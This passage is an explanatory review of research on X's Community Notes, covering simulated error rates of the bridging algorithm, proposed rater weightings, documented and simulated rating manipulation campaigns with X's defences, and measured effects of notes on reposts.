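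Since 93% of Helpful notes don't link to professional fact-checks, Borenstein and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that high-quality notes can't be produced independently of professional fact-checking. But counting links understates the dependence, because a contributor can read a fact-check and cite only the documents it mentions. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhao and Naaman in which community notes were faster than professional fact-checks but tended to build on them for common subjects.

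This reliance also matters for the argument that biases cancel. If raters on both sides accept a note because they trust the same fact-check, their agreement adds little to what the fact-checker already established. Not all raters trust fact-checkers, though. Notes with links to fact-checkers got more tags for good sources, but also more tags for missing or unreliable ones.

### Simulated notes with known answers

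We can't count how many truly helpful notes on X the algorithm misses, because nobody has a list of them all. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters. They gave every note a true intercept and factor, and every rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then generated ratings from these values. They ran X's published code on the ratings and compared its decisions with the true values. They counted a note as truly helpful if its true intercept was above 0.40 and its true factor was within 0.5 of zero.

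The study measured four kinds of error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are truly helpful, and the algorithm publishes 110 of them along with 40 of the other 800.

| Error rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of truly helpful notes that stay hidden | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are not truly helpful | 40 of 150 (27%) |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 40 of 800 (5%) |
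| Waste | Share of hidden notes that are truly helpful | 90 of 850 (11%) |

The last two rates are low here mainly because most notes are unhelpful and most stay hidden. The algorithm misses almost half of the good notes, but someone who looked only at those two rates would think it was working well.

The first simulation was an ideal case in which every rater rated every note. The main simulations copied the uneven distribution of ratings on X, where some notes get far more ratings than others. All raters were honest in all of these simulations.

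| | Everyone rates everything | Realistic, sparse ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and raters | 2,000 and 2,000 | 20,000 and 10,750 |
| Average ratings per note | 2,000 | 92 |
| Suppression | 1.3% | Above 40% |
| Pollution | 7.0% | Up to almost 80% |
| Infiltration | 2.7% | Rarely above 20% |
| Waste | 0.5% | Rarely above 20% |

Sparse ratings are a likely cause of the high suppression rate, because the model's penalties can keep a good note's score below 0.40 when the note has few ratings. But the two simulations differed in other ways, including how widely the notes' true helpfulness varied, so sparsity may not explain the whole gap. The paper also gives inconsistent suppression rates. Its results section puts the rate above 40% in all conditions, but its discussion gives 30–40% for the baseline, in which neither notes nor raters are polarized.

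Uneven leniency among raters pushed suppression above 80%. In the simulation, a rater calls a note helpful when the sum of μ (0.17), the rater's leniency, the note's intercept and the viewpoint term is clearly above 0.5, and unhelpful when it is clearly below. For two notes with true intercepts of 0.10 and 0.45, ignoring viewpoint, a very lenient rater (+0.5) gets sums of 0.77 and 1.12 and calls both helpful. A very harsh rater (−0.5) gets −0.23 and 0.12 and calls both unhelpful. Neither rater's votes help the algorithm tell the notes apart, so the more such raters there are, the less information it has.

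Polarized notes mainly affected pollution, which rose to almost 80%. This is partly because few notes count as truly helpful under the definition when most lean strongly to one side, so even a small number of wrongly published notes can outnumber the rightly published ones. The penalties may also contribute by making a slanted note look more neutral. For example, a note with a true factor of 0.55 should stay hidden, but it passes if the model estimates 0.45.

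Suppression and pollution also rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. This fits the idea behind bridging, since a rating from someone on the other side gives the algorithm more information.

The error rates don't measure how bad the errors were. In the baseline, published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, so most of the wrongly published ones must have fallen just short of the standard. The notes left hidden were about 53% more helpful than they would have been under perfect selection. The main problem with honest, unpolarized raters is therefore that good notes go unpublished.

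It is unclear how well these results apply to X. Truong and colleagues matched the simulation to X's mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings and to the number of ratings per note and per rater. Many different settings for polarization and leniency reproduce that mix equally well, so the extreme figures are only possibilities. The simulation also assumes a single axis of bias, as the algorithm does. Truong and colleagues see this as the easiest test the algorithm could face, so its errors there suggest that it may also do badly in more complicated real conditions, where some raters also vote down good notes on purpose. But the simulated notes make no factual claims, and their helpfulness is just a number, so the error rates don't measure how often published notes are false.

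### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

Once the standard model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint, it treats everyone's judgment as equally informative. Goyal and colleagues propose adding one number per rater, called quality sensitivity, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to a note's quality. Their model is called quality-sensitive matrix factorization:

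predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + (quality sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)

The standard model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1. The new one is fitted as follows:

1. Set every sensitivity to 1 and fit the model as usual.
2. From each rating, subtract μ, the rater intercept and the product of the factors. The remainder should reflect the note's quality, plus noise.
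3. For each rater, multiply each remainder by that note's intercept and add up the results. Divide by the sum of the squared note intercepts. This gives the rater's sensitivity, which a penalty then pulls towards 1 and which can't fall below zero.
4. Fit the model again with the new sensitivities, and repeat from step 2 for five rounds in total.

Suppose two notes have intercepts of 0.5 and −0.5. A rater with remainders of 0.4 and −0.4 gets a sensitivity of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 before the penalty. A rater with a remainder of 0.3 for both notes gets zero, because their ratings don't distinguish the good note from the bad one.

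Goyal and colleagues tested the model on 45 million ratings from May to October 2024. Sensitivity seems to be a real trait. They randomly split each person's ratings into two halves and estimated sensitivity separately from each half. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 overall and 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. Most people's influence changed little, but the lowest 1% had less than half the normal weight.

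The new model's main advantage is speed. On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the model's own later estimate, so Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also do well. They therefore ran a second test on synthetic ratings, where they knew each note's true quality. The new model's error was about 6% lower when all raters were good, and 26% lower when 30% of them were honest but careless, voting by party, at random or always the same way.

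The model also offers some protection against manipulation. Goyal and colleagues simulated 100 groups of like-minded raters who gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other side. With 10 to 80 raters per group, the average squared shift in the attacked notes' scores was 8–39% smaller than in the standard model. The attackers still did considerable damage. They could also build a good record with honest ratings and then use that record to attack a few chosen notes, and a large enough group could shift the scores the model uses to evaluate raters.

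### Rewarding consistency instead of agreement

Alimohammadi and colleagues worry that judging raters by the consensus makes them conform. X has judged raters this way since September 2022, through their rating impact scores. In the paper's model, each rating is a weighted average of the rater's own opinion and the consensus the rater expects. If a rater would privately rate a note 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8 and gives their own opinion 70% of the weight, they report 0.38. If many raters do this, their ratings are no longer independent, and the proof that the model recovers true helpfulness no longer applies.

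X's data show signs of conformity. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. But the study divides its data at October 1, 2022, and Borenstein and colleagues date the program's public launch to the same month. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around then. An influx of new raters and notes can change everyone's estimated position, so conformity is a plausible but unproven explanation.

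The proposed remedy gives more weight to raters whose ratings are more predictable. It first fits the standard model and calculates the prediction error for each rating. It then averages each rater's squared errors and fits the model again, weighting each rating by one divided by its rater's average. A rater with an average of 0.04 gets a weight of 25, four times the weight of a rater with an average of 0.16. Someone who often disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as their disagreement is consistent.

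Alimohammadi and colleagues tested this by predicting ratings one week ahead, from July 2023 to June 2024. The mean error was 5.73% lower than with the standard model, and the median error was 27.99% lower. The much larger drop in the median suggests that many of the large errors remained.

Goyal and colleagues reject this type of weighting because it rewards the wrong people. A strict partisan is easy to predict from their rater factor, and someone who calls every note helpful is also easy to predict. Both have small residuals and gain influence, while a thoughtful person whose opinions don't fit the axis loses it. When Goyal and colleagues calculated similar weights on their own data, the weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was, but quality sensitivity was almost unrelated to extremity.

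This is a strong objection to measuring reliability by predictability. But quality sensitivity rewards people whose judgments move with the shared estimate of quality, which is the weakness Alimohammadi and colleagues set out to remove. An expert who notices an error that everyone else has missed loses influence at first. Goyal and colleagues expect such experts to regain it when later ratings prove them right, which assumes that the other raters eventually notice the error too.

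Neither paper tests whether its weights would select notes that are more often true. To test this, experts would have to check a large set of notes, including ones that X never displayed. The vaccine sample would help little, because nearly all of its notes were accurate and any method of choosing among them would look good.

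## Coordinated raters and the defences against them

The errors described so far came from honest raters, but raters can also coordinate to get a note published or keep it hidden. Bridging makes the simplest plan, adding as many votes as possible, almost useless. But bridging depends on knowing who usually disagrees with whom, and Community Notes infers that from past ratings, which the raters choose themselves.

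### Why extra votes are not enough

Under majority rule, anyone with enough accounts could publish any note. On X they would also know how many votes they needed, because the company publishes the code and the ratings. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team behind the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues give this as a reason they couldn't simply add up votes. They tested several kinds of algorithm, including variants of PageRank, which Google uses to rank web pages. Bridging did best in their tests, and they liked that it resists manipulation.

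The straight-line picture of the rating model explains this resistance. In an earlier example, ten raters with a factor of −0.5 all found a note helpful, and its intercept was 0.33. If 10,000 people with the same factor found it helpful, the intercept would still be 0.33, because all their points lie in the same place and the extra ratings don't change which line fits best. If the penalties are added up the way Selvam and colleagues say X does it, the intercept rises with more such ratings but never exceeds 0.36. Either way, the note stays below the threshold of 0.40.

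Baxter's team sees the consequences of rating as another protection. A partisan who wants to pass for someone on the other side has to help publish notes they dislike and oppose notes they like. That is a real deterrent for someone who cares about politics in general, but much less of one for someone who cares about only one note or runs accounts that don't reflect anyone's real opinions.

Hiding a note is easier than publishing one, because a note must meet every condition to appear and failing any one of them keeps it hidden. To promote a bad note, a group of partisans needs apparent support from both sides, so some of its members must pass as raters from the other side. The same group can suppress a good note by rating it down, without disguising their views. Note Q from the earlier example had an intercept of 0.52 after ten ratings, with 80% support on each side. If three more raters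 at −0.5 reject it, the intercept drops below 0.39.

### Voting good notes down

Truong and colleagues added dishonest raters to the simulation from the previous section. These "bad raters" judged unhelpful notes honestly. When a note's true intercept was 0.40 or more, they swapped their answers, so a note that deserved "helpful" got "not helpful".

At first the bad raters each acted alone, swapping their answers on any helpful note. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and swapped every time, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When they swapped only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

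X's rater filter should prevent this, since it drops people whose ratings match fewer than about two thirds of the first-round verdicts. In the simulation, it worked well while bad raters were fairly uncommon. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, it stopped removing them, because their ratings were shifting the verdicts that the filter uses to judge them.

A simplified case shows how that can happen. Suppose a bad rater has rated 30 notes that reached a verdict, 18 poor and 12 good, and matches the verdict only on the poor ones. That is 60%, so the filter drops the rater. Now suppose there are enough bad raters to stop three of the good notes from reaching a verdict. Those three no longer count, so the same rater matches 18 of 27, which is exactly two thirds. The rater keeps their vote and helps to hold down more good notes in the second round of scoring.

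Truong and colleagues then had the bad raters target only helpful notes from one side of the axis, as partisans might do to protect their own politicians. The two sides' suppression rates began to diverge when bad raters reached about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, every helpful note on the targeted side stayed hidden. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the share from the other side rose slightly.

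A one-sided attack probably needs more people because the model can partly attribute the attackers' ratings to their viewpoint. Raters who reject only notes from the positive side look like people at the negative end of the axis, and the algorithm discounts their opposition just as it discounts partisan support. This protection weakens if honest raters are polarized, or if they mostly rate one side's notes. Depending on these conditions, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to hide 90% of the helpful notes on the targeted side.

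The damage also went beyond notes that narrowly missed the threshold. With 25% bad raters, the targeted notes that still appeared were on average 55% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared, compared with a gap of about 1% with honest raters.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many people a real campaign needs. Among X's roughly 1.3 million contributors, 12% would be more than 150,000 people. But the simulation spread everyone's ratings at random, so a group with 12% of the raters supplied about 12% of the ratings on each note, or roughly 11 out of an average of 92. A real group targets the notes it cares about, and 11 people are easy to find. A total breakdown of Community Notes is therefore unlikely, but hiding a few chosen notes may take far fewer people. However, a group that repeatedly rates the same notes leaves a pattern that X can look for, unlike randomly spread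 ratings.

Selvam and colleagues studied suppression of real notes in X's public data and found that a handful of hostile ratings could bring the intercepts of many Helpful notes below 0.40. Two of X's rules affect the exact number of ratings needed. In some cases, a note that already has Helpful status keeps it until its intercept falls below 0.39, which makes it slightly harder to suppress. But if many raters tag a note with complaints, such as unreliable sources, X raises the required intercept to 0.50. This rule is meant to catch bad notes, but it also makes good ones easier to suppress.

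### Documented campaigns

The best-documented case comes from Britain's 2024 general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked to remove notes from posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The group voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts. It also wrote its own notes saying that no note was needed, sometimes with identical wording. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

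There is strong evidence that the five accounts coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused notes to disappear. Notes on the 84 posts lost their Helpful status more often than usual, and Indicator takes this as a sign that even a small group can be fairly effective. But notes on political posts and on posts by influential users disappear more often anyway, and other people rated these notes too. Ordinary Conservative voters who saw a note under their leader's post may have rejected it without coordinating. The group also failed to remove some notes, and its objections were not always wrong. Rerunning X's public code without the five accounts would isolate their effect by showing which notes come back.

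Some campaigns recruit raters openly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reports on Shadow of Ezra, an account on X with a Telegram channel of more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 it posted a false claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A corrective note reached Helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

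The order of events fits a successful campaign, but this is only one note. In the study of note stability described earlier, 30% of displayed notes lost Helpful status, and most of those had no known campaign against them. It is also unclear how many of the subscribers were Community Notes contributors, whose ratings are the only ones that count.

Other reports show at most an intention to manipulate Community Notes, not that any note changed status. Days before the 2024 US presidential election, the conservative outlet The Federalist accused Kamala Harris's campaign of targeting X in *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024). It cited a user of the campaign's Discord server who described a plan for volunteers to swarm the site and block unwelcome notes. In February 2025, Elon Musk said that Community Notes were "being gamed", according to Indicator (2025).

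All of these cases involve hiding notes. That fits the idea that suppression is easier, but suppression may also be easier to notice. A public appeal to vote a note down leaves a record, and people see when a note vanishes from a famous politician's post, whereas a dubious note that gains support looks much like any other note.

### Manufactured agreement

Promotion is the harder task. Selvam and colleagues studied how hard it is using all the data X had released up to January 2025, including 126.9 million ratings. They assumed an attacker who controls several accounts, can rate any note and can see whatever X makes public, but has no inside access and exploits no software bugs.

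The system is vulnerable because it infers a rater's viewpoint, called the rater factor, from the account's rating history. Whoever controls the account controls that history, so one person can make several accounts look like people who usually disagree. When those accounts all support the same note, the algorithm treats their support as agreement across the divide. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. In a simulation with 100 such accounts, the algorithm gave them rater factors from −0.4 to 0.4, so they appeared to come from both sides and the middle. The researchers used a copy of the data and did not manipulate any notes on X.

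They then calculated how many added ratings would lift each note's intercept above 0.40, excluding notes old enough for X to have locked their status. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten added ratings.

| Note intercept before the attack | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
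| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could pass with fewer than ten ratings. This assumes that the attacker's accounts can take any position found among real raters. The simulated accounts did not get as far from the centre as some real raters, so 7.0% is closer to what the study demonstrated.

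Most of the vulnerable notes in the lower half have intercepts between 0.13 and 0.24. Only 1.0% of the lowest quarter could pass, compared with 10.7% of the whole lower half, so about a fifth of the notes in that range could. Notes that raters on both sides clearly reject are safe from an attack of this size. These figures measure how many notes a small group could push over the threshold, not how much misinformation it could publish, because a note with a low intercept isn't necessarily false.

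The calculation may overstate the number of ratings an attacker needs, because it adds the best next rating one at a time, which may not produce the smallest combination. But it may also understate the number, because it covers only the intercept, and X applies other checks before it displays a note. It also assumes that nobody else reacts, although a poor note may soon lose its status as new ratings arrive after it is displayed.

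### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating a single note as

cost = model training + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating)

Training a model to estimate where notes lie on the axis costs almost nothing, because X's data are free and the computation is small. An account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month on a cheap American plan. Casting a rating takes about ten seconds, which costs five cents at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost about $30.50, of which $30 is for the accounts.

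The accounts make up most of the cost, but $30.50 is not a realistic price for an attack. The formula leaves out the work of giving each account a rating history. At five cents per rating, the labour for more than 60 past ratings costs more than a month of the account's phone number. It also leaves out the six months before a new account becomes eligible. However, an attacker could spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes, and could automate some of the work. Selvam and colleagues offer the formula mainly as a way to compare defences by which part of the cost each one raises.

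Most of the obvious defences would also hurt honest users. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to get but exclude some legitimate contributors. Tests that block automated rating would slow down everyone. A higher threshold would hide more good notes. X could withhold its data to make the system harder to model, but it would lose the outside scrutiny that the data allow.

X's own principles also rule out the most direct remedy, which is to reverse a note's status by hand. Baxter and colleagues say that the company has no button for promoting or demoting a note and has never changed the status of an individual one, though it could remove a note that broke the platform's rules. If coordinated raters get a note published, X can still suspend their accounts or change the algorithm. Its defences therefore have to be general rules that run on every note.

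### Looking for raters who move together

One of these rules is meant to find accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. Selvam and colleagues describe several methods X uses to find groups of such accounts. X can discard a group's ratings, or score the notes again without them and see which intercepts change a lot.

This defence catches attackers who reuse their accounts, because each note they rate together makes the pattern clearer. It is much less likely to catch a group that acts together only once. Attackers can vary their behaviour or rotate accounts, but that means buying more accounts, so the defence makes a long campaign more expensive even when it doesn't catch anyone.

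Honest raters also move together, which makes coordination hard to detect. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, studied 18.2 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning. Raters kept returning to posts by the same authors. As a person's ratings increased, the number of different authors they covered levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. Two people who both follow a senator closely will rate many of the same notes, often in the same way, without any contact. If X makes its detector strict enough to catch small coordinated groups, it therefore risks silencing honest fans too.

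### Rescoring without the busiest raters

To limit the influence of a few very active accounts, X also recalculates each note's intercept without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new intercept falls below a set level, the note needs more ratings before it can appear. This check becomes more useful as an attack grows, because accounts that an attacker uses on many notes will eventually belong to the excluded 0.1%, but it does nothing against accounts that rate rarely.

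Nudo and colleagues show why X might want such a check. In the full public data up to December 2025, about 20% of contributors gave 80% of the ratings. The researchers estimated each rater's political leaning from how they rated notes on Democrats' and Republicans' posts. The most active raters were the most polarized, and the top tenth leaned towards the Republicans.

They then ran X's public code without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes (3%) lost that status. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, less than 1% of all contributors, produced a set of Not Helpful notes that overlapped with the original set by only 69%.

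The finding that ten people out of 1.3 million can affect thousands of notes doesn't show that they abused the system. Ratings are scarce and very active raters supply a large share of them, so removing theirs leaves some notes with too little support to pass. The study did not remove an equal number of ratings at random for comparison, so part of the change may come from notes that were close to the threshold. It also allowed the status of old notes to change, which X does not.

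The same result gives an idea of the check's downside. If X counts the 0.1% among all contributors, the check leaves out about 1,300 people, far more than ten. Some of the notes it holds back will be ones a clique pushed through. Others will be good notes that happened to depend on diligent volunteers, and these will appear later, or not at all if no further ratings arrive.

Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one person can contribute, or giving less weight to people who rate heavily. Either rule would apply to everyone all the time, whereas X's check leaves the normal score unchanged and only delays notes that fail it. Goyal and colleagues' quality-sensitive model also reweights raters, but it only partly reduced the damage from simulated attacks.

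### Asking people the attacker did not choose

Coordinated raters rely on choosing their target, so Selvam and colleagues proposed a check based on population-sampled ratings, which the system requests from contributors it selects. X started using the check before their paper came out.

Contributors on X rate many notes because they come across them or somebody sends them a link. They also rate notes when X asks them to, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". The new check scores each note again using only the ratings that X requested. If this score differs from the normal one by more than a set margin, the note can't get Helpful status. Contributors can still rate any note without being asked, and those ratings count towards the normal score.

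An attacker's accounts can now influence the second score only if X happens to ask them about the note the attacker is targeting. Suppose X asks 1% of contributors about each note. To get ten requested ratings, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, and the monthly cost would rise from about $30 to about $3,000. X doesn't have to ask contributors for more identification or withhold any data. The minimum of four helpful ratings from each side adds little protection, because the attacker's accounts already appear to come from both sides.

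The check works only if enough of the people X asks respond, attackers can't predict or influence whom it asks, and the attackers' accounts are a small share of the pool. In a country with few contributors, a network that makes up a fifth of them will supply about a fifth of the sample.

Small samples are a further problem because a good note can score far lower with ten ratings than with 100 in the same proportions, as with note Q earlier. If X has only ten requested ratings for a good note, the two scores could differ widely without any manipulation. X would have to allow for this when it sets the margin, but a wider margin also lets more manipulation through. Selvam and colleagues do not report how many notes the check has blocked or how many of those deserved to appear.

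More importantly, the check and the rescoring without the busiest raters can only hold notes back. Suppose a Telegram channel sends fifty people to vote down an accurate note. The requested ratings may show that other contributors on both sides find it helpful, but the rule as Selvam and colleagues describe it doesn't restore the note. Of the three defences, only the search for correlated raters can restore it, because it can discard the hostile ratings. X's protection is therefore weakest against suppression, which is what all the documented campaigns attempted.

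Truong and colleagues suggest two defences. X could filter out raters who consistently undervalue notes that get published, instead of judging everyone by their overall match with the verdicts. It could also watch for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published. In their simulation that share fell dramatically, but the algorithm also became worse at telling which side a note belonged to, so X would need an independent way to classify the notes.

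### Openness and places without it

X's openness helps both attackers and the people looking for them. Attackers can easily study the scoring code and data, but outsiders can also see how each pseudonymous contributor rated each note, so they can pick out five accounts that voted down nearly every correction on one party's posts. Meta's platforms and TikTok release no comparable data, which gives attackers less to work with, but journalists would have no ratings to search for a similar group on Facebook.

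The Oversight Board doubts that these defences are enough in some countries. It advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes where networks have repeatedly coordinated large numbers of accounts to spread deceptive information. The system assumes that contributors are diverse, independent and acting in good faith. The Board warns that where this assumption fails, the notes themselves could become a tool of manipulation. It expects the risk to grow as AI makes coordinated networks easier to create and run.

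## What displayed notes do to posts, readers and authors

By the time a note passes all of X's checks and appears under a post, many people have already seen the post. In the two largest studies, users reposted a post about half as often once the note appeared, but the post's total reposts fell by only 12% to 15% because notes come late. Notes also make readers somewhat less likely to believe a false claim. They seem to have little effect on authors, who keep their followers and go on posting much as before.

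### Estimating what would have happened without the note

The effect of notes on a post's spread is hard to measure. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* that tweets from verified accounts with many followers attracted more notes. Such tweets also spread further, so comparing posts with and without notes could make notes appear to increase spread. Comparing a post before and after its note could make the note appear to reduce spread, because half of a typical tweet's views come in the first 80 minutes and reposts would drop after the note even if nobody read it.

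Researchers therefore estimate how a noted post would have done without its note by comparing it with posts whose proposed notes never became public. One method, difference-in-differences, compares how quickly reposts decline for the two kinds of post. Suppose a noted post gets 100 reposts an hour before its note appears and 20 afterwards, while a similar post without a visible note drops from 100 to 50 at the same age. The noted post would probably have dropped to 50 anyway, so the note reduced its hourly reposts by 60%, from 50 to 20. This assumes that reposts of both posts would have declined at the same rate without the note.

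The other method, synthetic control, compares each noted post with a weighted average of several other posts. Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears. At the same age, post A has 900 and post B has 1,300, so an average weighted three quarters to A and one quarter to B is also 1,000. Two days later, A has 1,300 and B has 2,100, so the weighted average is 1,500. If the noted post has only 1,250, the note prevented 250 reposts. That is 50% of the 500 reposts expected after the note appeared, but only 17% of the 1,500 expected in total. Both percentages are correct, and most of the apparent disagreement about how well notes work comes from whether the first or the second kind is reported.

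Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Their mixtures matched each noted post's recent history of views, replies, likes and reposts, its author's followers, and the shape of its repost chains.

Either method can fail if something else slows a post just as its note appears. For example, a newspaper might debunk the claim, persuading raters to approve the note and users to stop reposting. Slaughter and colleagues tested for this by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, so the slowdown seems to start with the note. The results also held when they limited the comparison to posts whose hidden notes had scored well. These checks make another cause unlikely, though they can't exclude it.

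### How much a note slows a post

Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, recording their engagement every five minutes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The table shows the averages for those 6,757 posts 48 hours after the note appeared.

| | Estimate without the note | Actual | Change after the note appeared | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% |
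| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Notes reduce a post's likes and reposts much more than its views. Some people who stopped liking and reposting may still agree with the post but not want to show it. Slaughter and colleagues also warn against dismissing the smaller fall in views, because seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later, even if they doubt it at first.

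A second study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), used difference-in-differences on a much longer period, with 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The researchers paired each noted post with a similar one whose proposed note had stayed hidden, which left 40,900 posts for the main analysis. Reposts fell by 61.2% in the 12 hours after a note appeared, and the effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. Over a post's first 36 hours, notes reduced its total reposts by 14.9% on average. The mean number of reposts fell by more, from an estimated 2,222 to 1,792 (19%), because that comparison gives more weight to posts with many reposts.

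The gap between 46% and 61% partly reflects the different periods the two studies covered. Slaughter and colleagues compared their result with monthly estimates from an earlier version of the second study, which ranged from 46% to 55% for March to June 2023. The effect then grew as Community Notes developed, which raised the average over the full 20 months. Two teams using different methods therefore got similar results for the same period, which is better evidence than either study alone.

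Twitter's own early experiment had also found that notes reduced engagement. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which users would see notes during their normal use of the site. Those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the noted tweets. Because they assigned users at random, the researchers did not need to find comparable posts. They thought the true effect was probably larger, because their records misclassified some users.

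But an experiment on individuals doesn't capture the effect on a whole chain of reposts. If everyone is 30% less likely to repost a post, the first step of the chain has 70% as many reposts as it otherwise would, the second 49% and the third 34%. This may be one reason the later studies of whole posts found larger effects than Twitter did.

### Why the delay matters so much

Slaughter and colleagues divided the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

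| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note appeared | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

A note that takes a day and a half to appear still deters many people from reposting, but by then hardly any reposts are left to prevent. The 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues found the same pattern. Posts in their data got half of their first 36 hours of reposts within about six hours, when only 13.5% of Helpful notes had appeared. The researchers estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, notes would have prevented 52.3% of all reposts. Notes appearing after more than 24 hours would have had no significant effect on the total.

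Very late notes can even bring a post new attention. In the slowest group, views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected and replies 27.0% higher, while likes were 22.2% lower. People may have come to look at the dispute or join in rather than to endorse the post.

### Which posts and which users respond most

The effect also varies with the type of post. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by 46–51% on posts with images or video and by 38% on text-only posts. Notes about altered media were among the most effective, perhaps because finding the original photo proves the alteration. The 2026 study can't confirm the difference between media and text posts, because its results section reports a weaker effect for posts with media and its discussion section reports a stronger one.

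Slaughter and colleagues found that later reposts fell by 55% on right-leaning posts and by 42% on left-leaning ones, even though Republicans are less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful, which gave reason to expect a weaker effect on right-leaning posts. Chuai and colleagues grouped reposts by the politics of the people reposting and found a drop of about 63% on both sides. Both results count against the idea that conservatives ignore notes. The difference between right-leaning and left-leaning posts may not be due to their politics, however, because they also differ in topic, audience and the kind of error they contain.

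How much a note reduces reposts seems to depend more on a user's relationship with the post's author than on the user's politics. Among users who had never interacted with the author, notes reduced reposts by 68%, compared with 59% among those who had. Notes also worked less well on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers, and on posts about politics or health.

The shape of the repost chains fits this explanation. Slaughter and colleagues compared noted and comparison posts that gained similar numbers of reposts after the note, and found that the noted ones had shorter chains. More of their reposts came from people who got the post directly from its author, and fewer from people further along the chain. Notes therefore limit a post's spread among strangers more than among the author's own audience, who may be most inclined to believe it.

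### Why an earlier study found no effect

The 2023 study by Chuai and colleagues, from largely the same research group as the 2026 one, found no evidence that Community Notes reduced engagement. It used 30,267 English tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. The researchers had only each tweet's final retweet and like counts, so they could not measure how engagement changed after a note appeared. Instead, they compared tweets from before and after Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and worldwide two months later.

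The American launch does not clearly show that displayed notes reduce retweets. After it, misleading tweets with a Helpful note got 35.5% fewer retweets than expected, relative to misleading tweets without one. But when the researchers ran the same test on tweets that contributors had described as *not* misleading, retweets fell by 39.5%. Twitter never displayed such notes, so the launch could not have affected these tweets through a visible correction. Something else must have changed at about the same time, perhaps the kind of tweet that contributors chose to check.

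When the researchers compared misleading tweets with these "not misleading" ones, the difference was no longer significant. The estimate was a fall of about 17% in retweets, with a 95% margin of error from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. The later studies found a 12–15% reduction in total retweets, which is well within that range. The earlier study was too imprecise to detect an effect of this size, so its result does not contradict theirs.

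Notes were also slower then. They appeared more than two days after the tweet on average, and the fastest took 80 minutes. The 2026 study likewise found smaller effects in the program's first months.

One finding from the earlier study is harder to reconcile with the later results. The researchers compared tweets whose notes scored just above 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below it. They found no drop in engagement at the threshold, and the margin of error for retweets ran from about 8% fewer to 48% more, which rules out a fall of 12–15%. But a tweet that is spreading quickly attracts more raters, and a good note needs enough ratings to reach 0.40. The tweets just above the threshold may therefore have been more popular before their notes appeared. The researchers could not check this without the tweets' histories, so the later studies give stronger evidence.

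### What readers believe and trust

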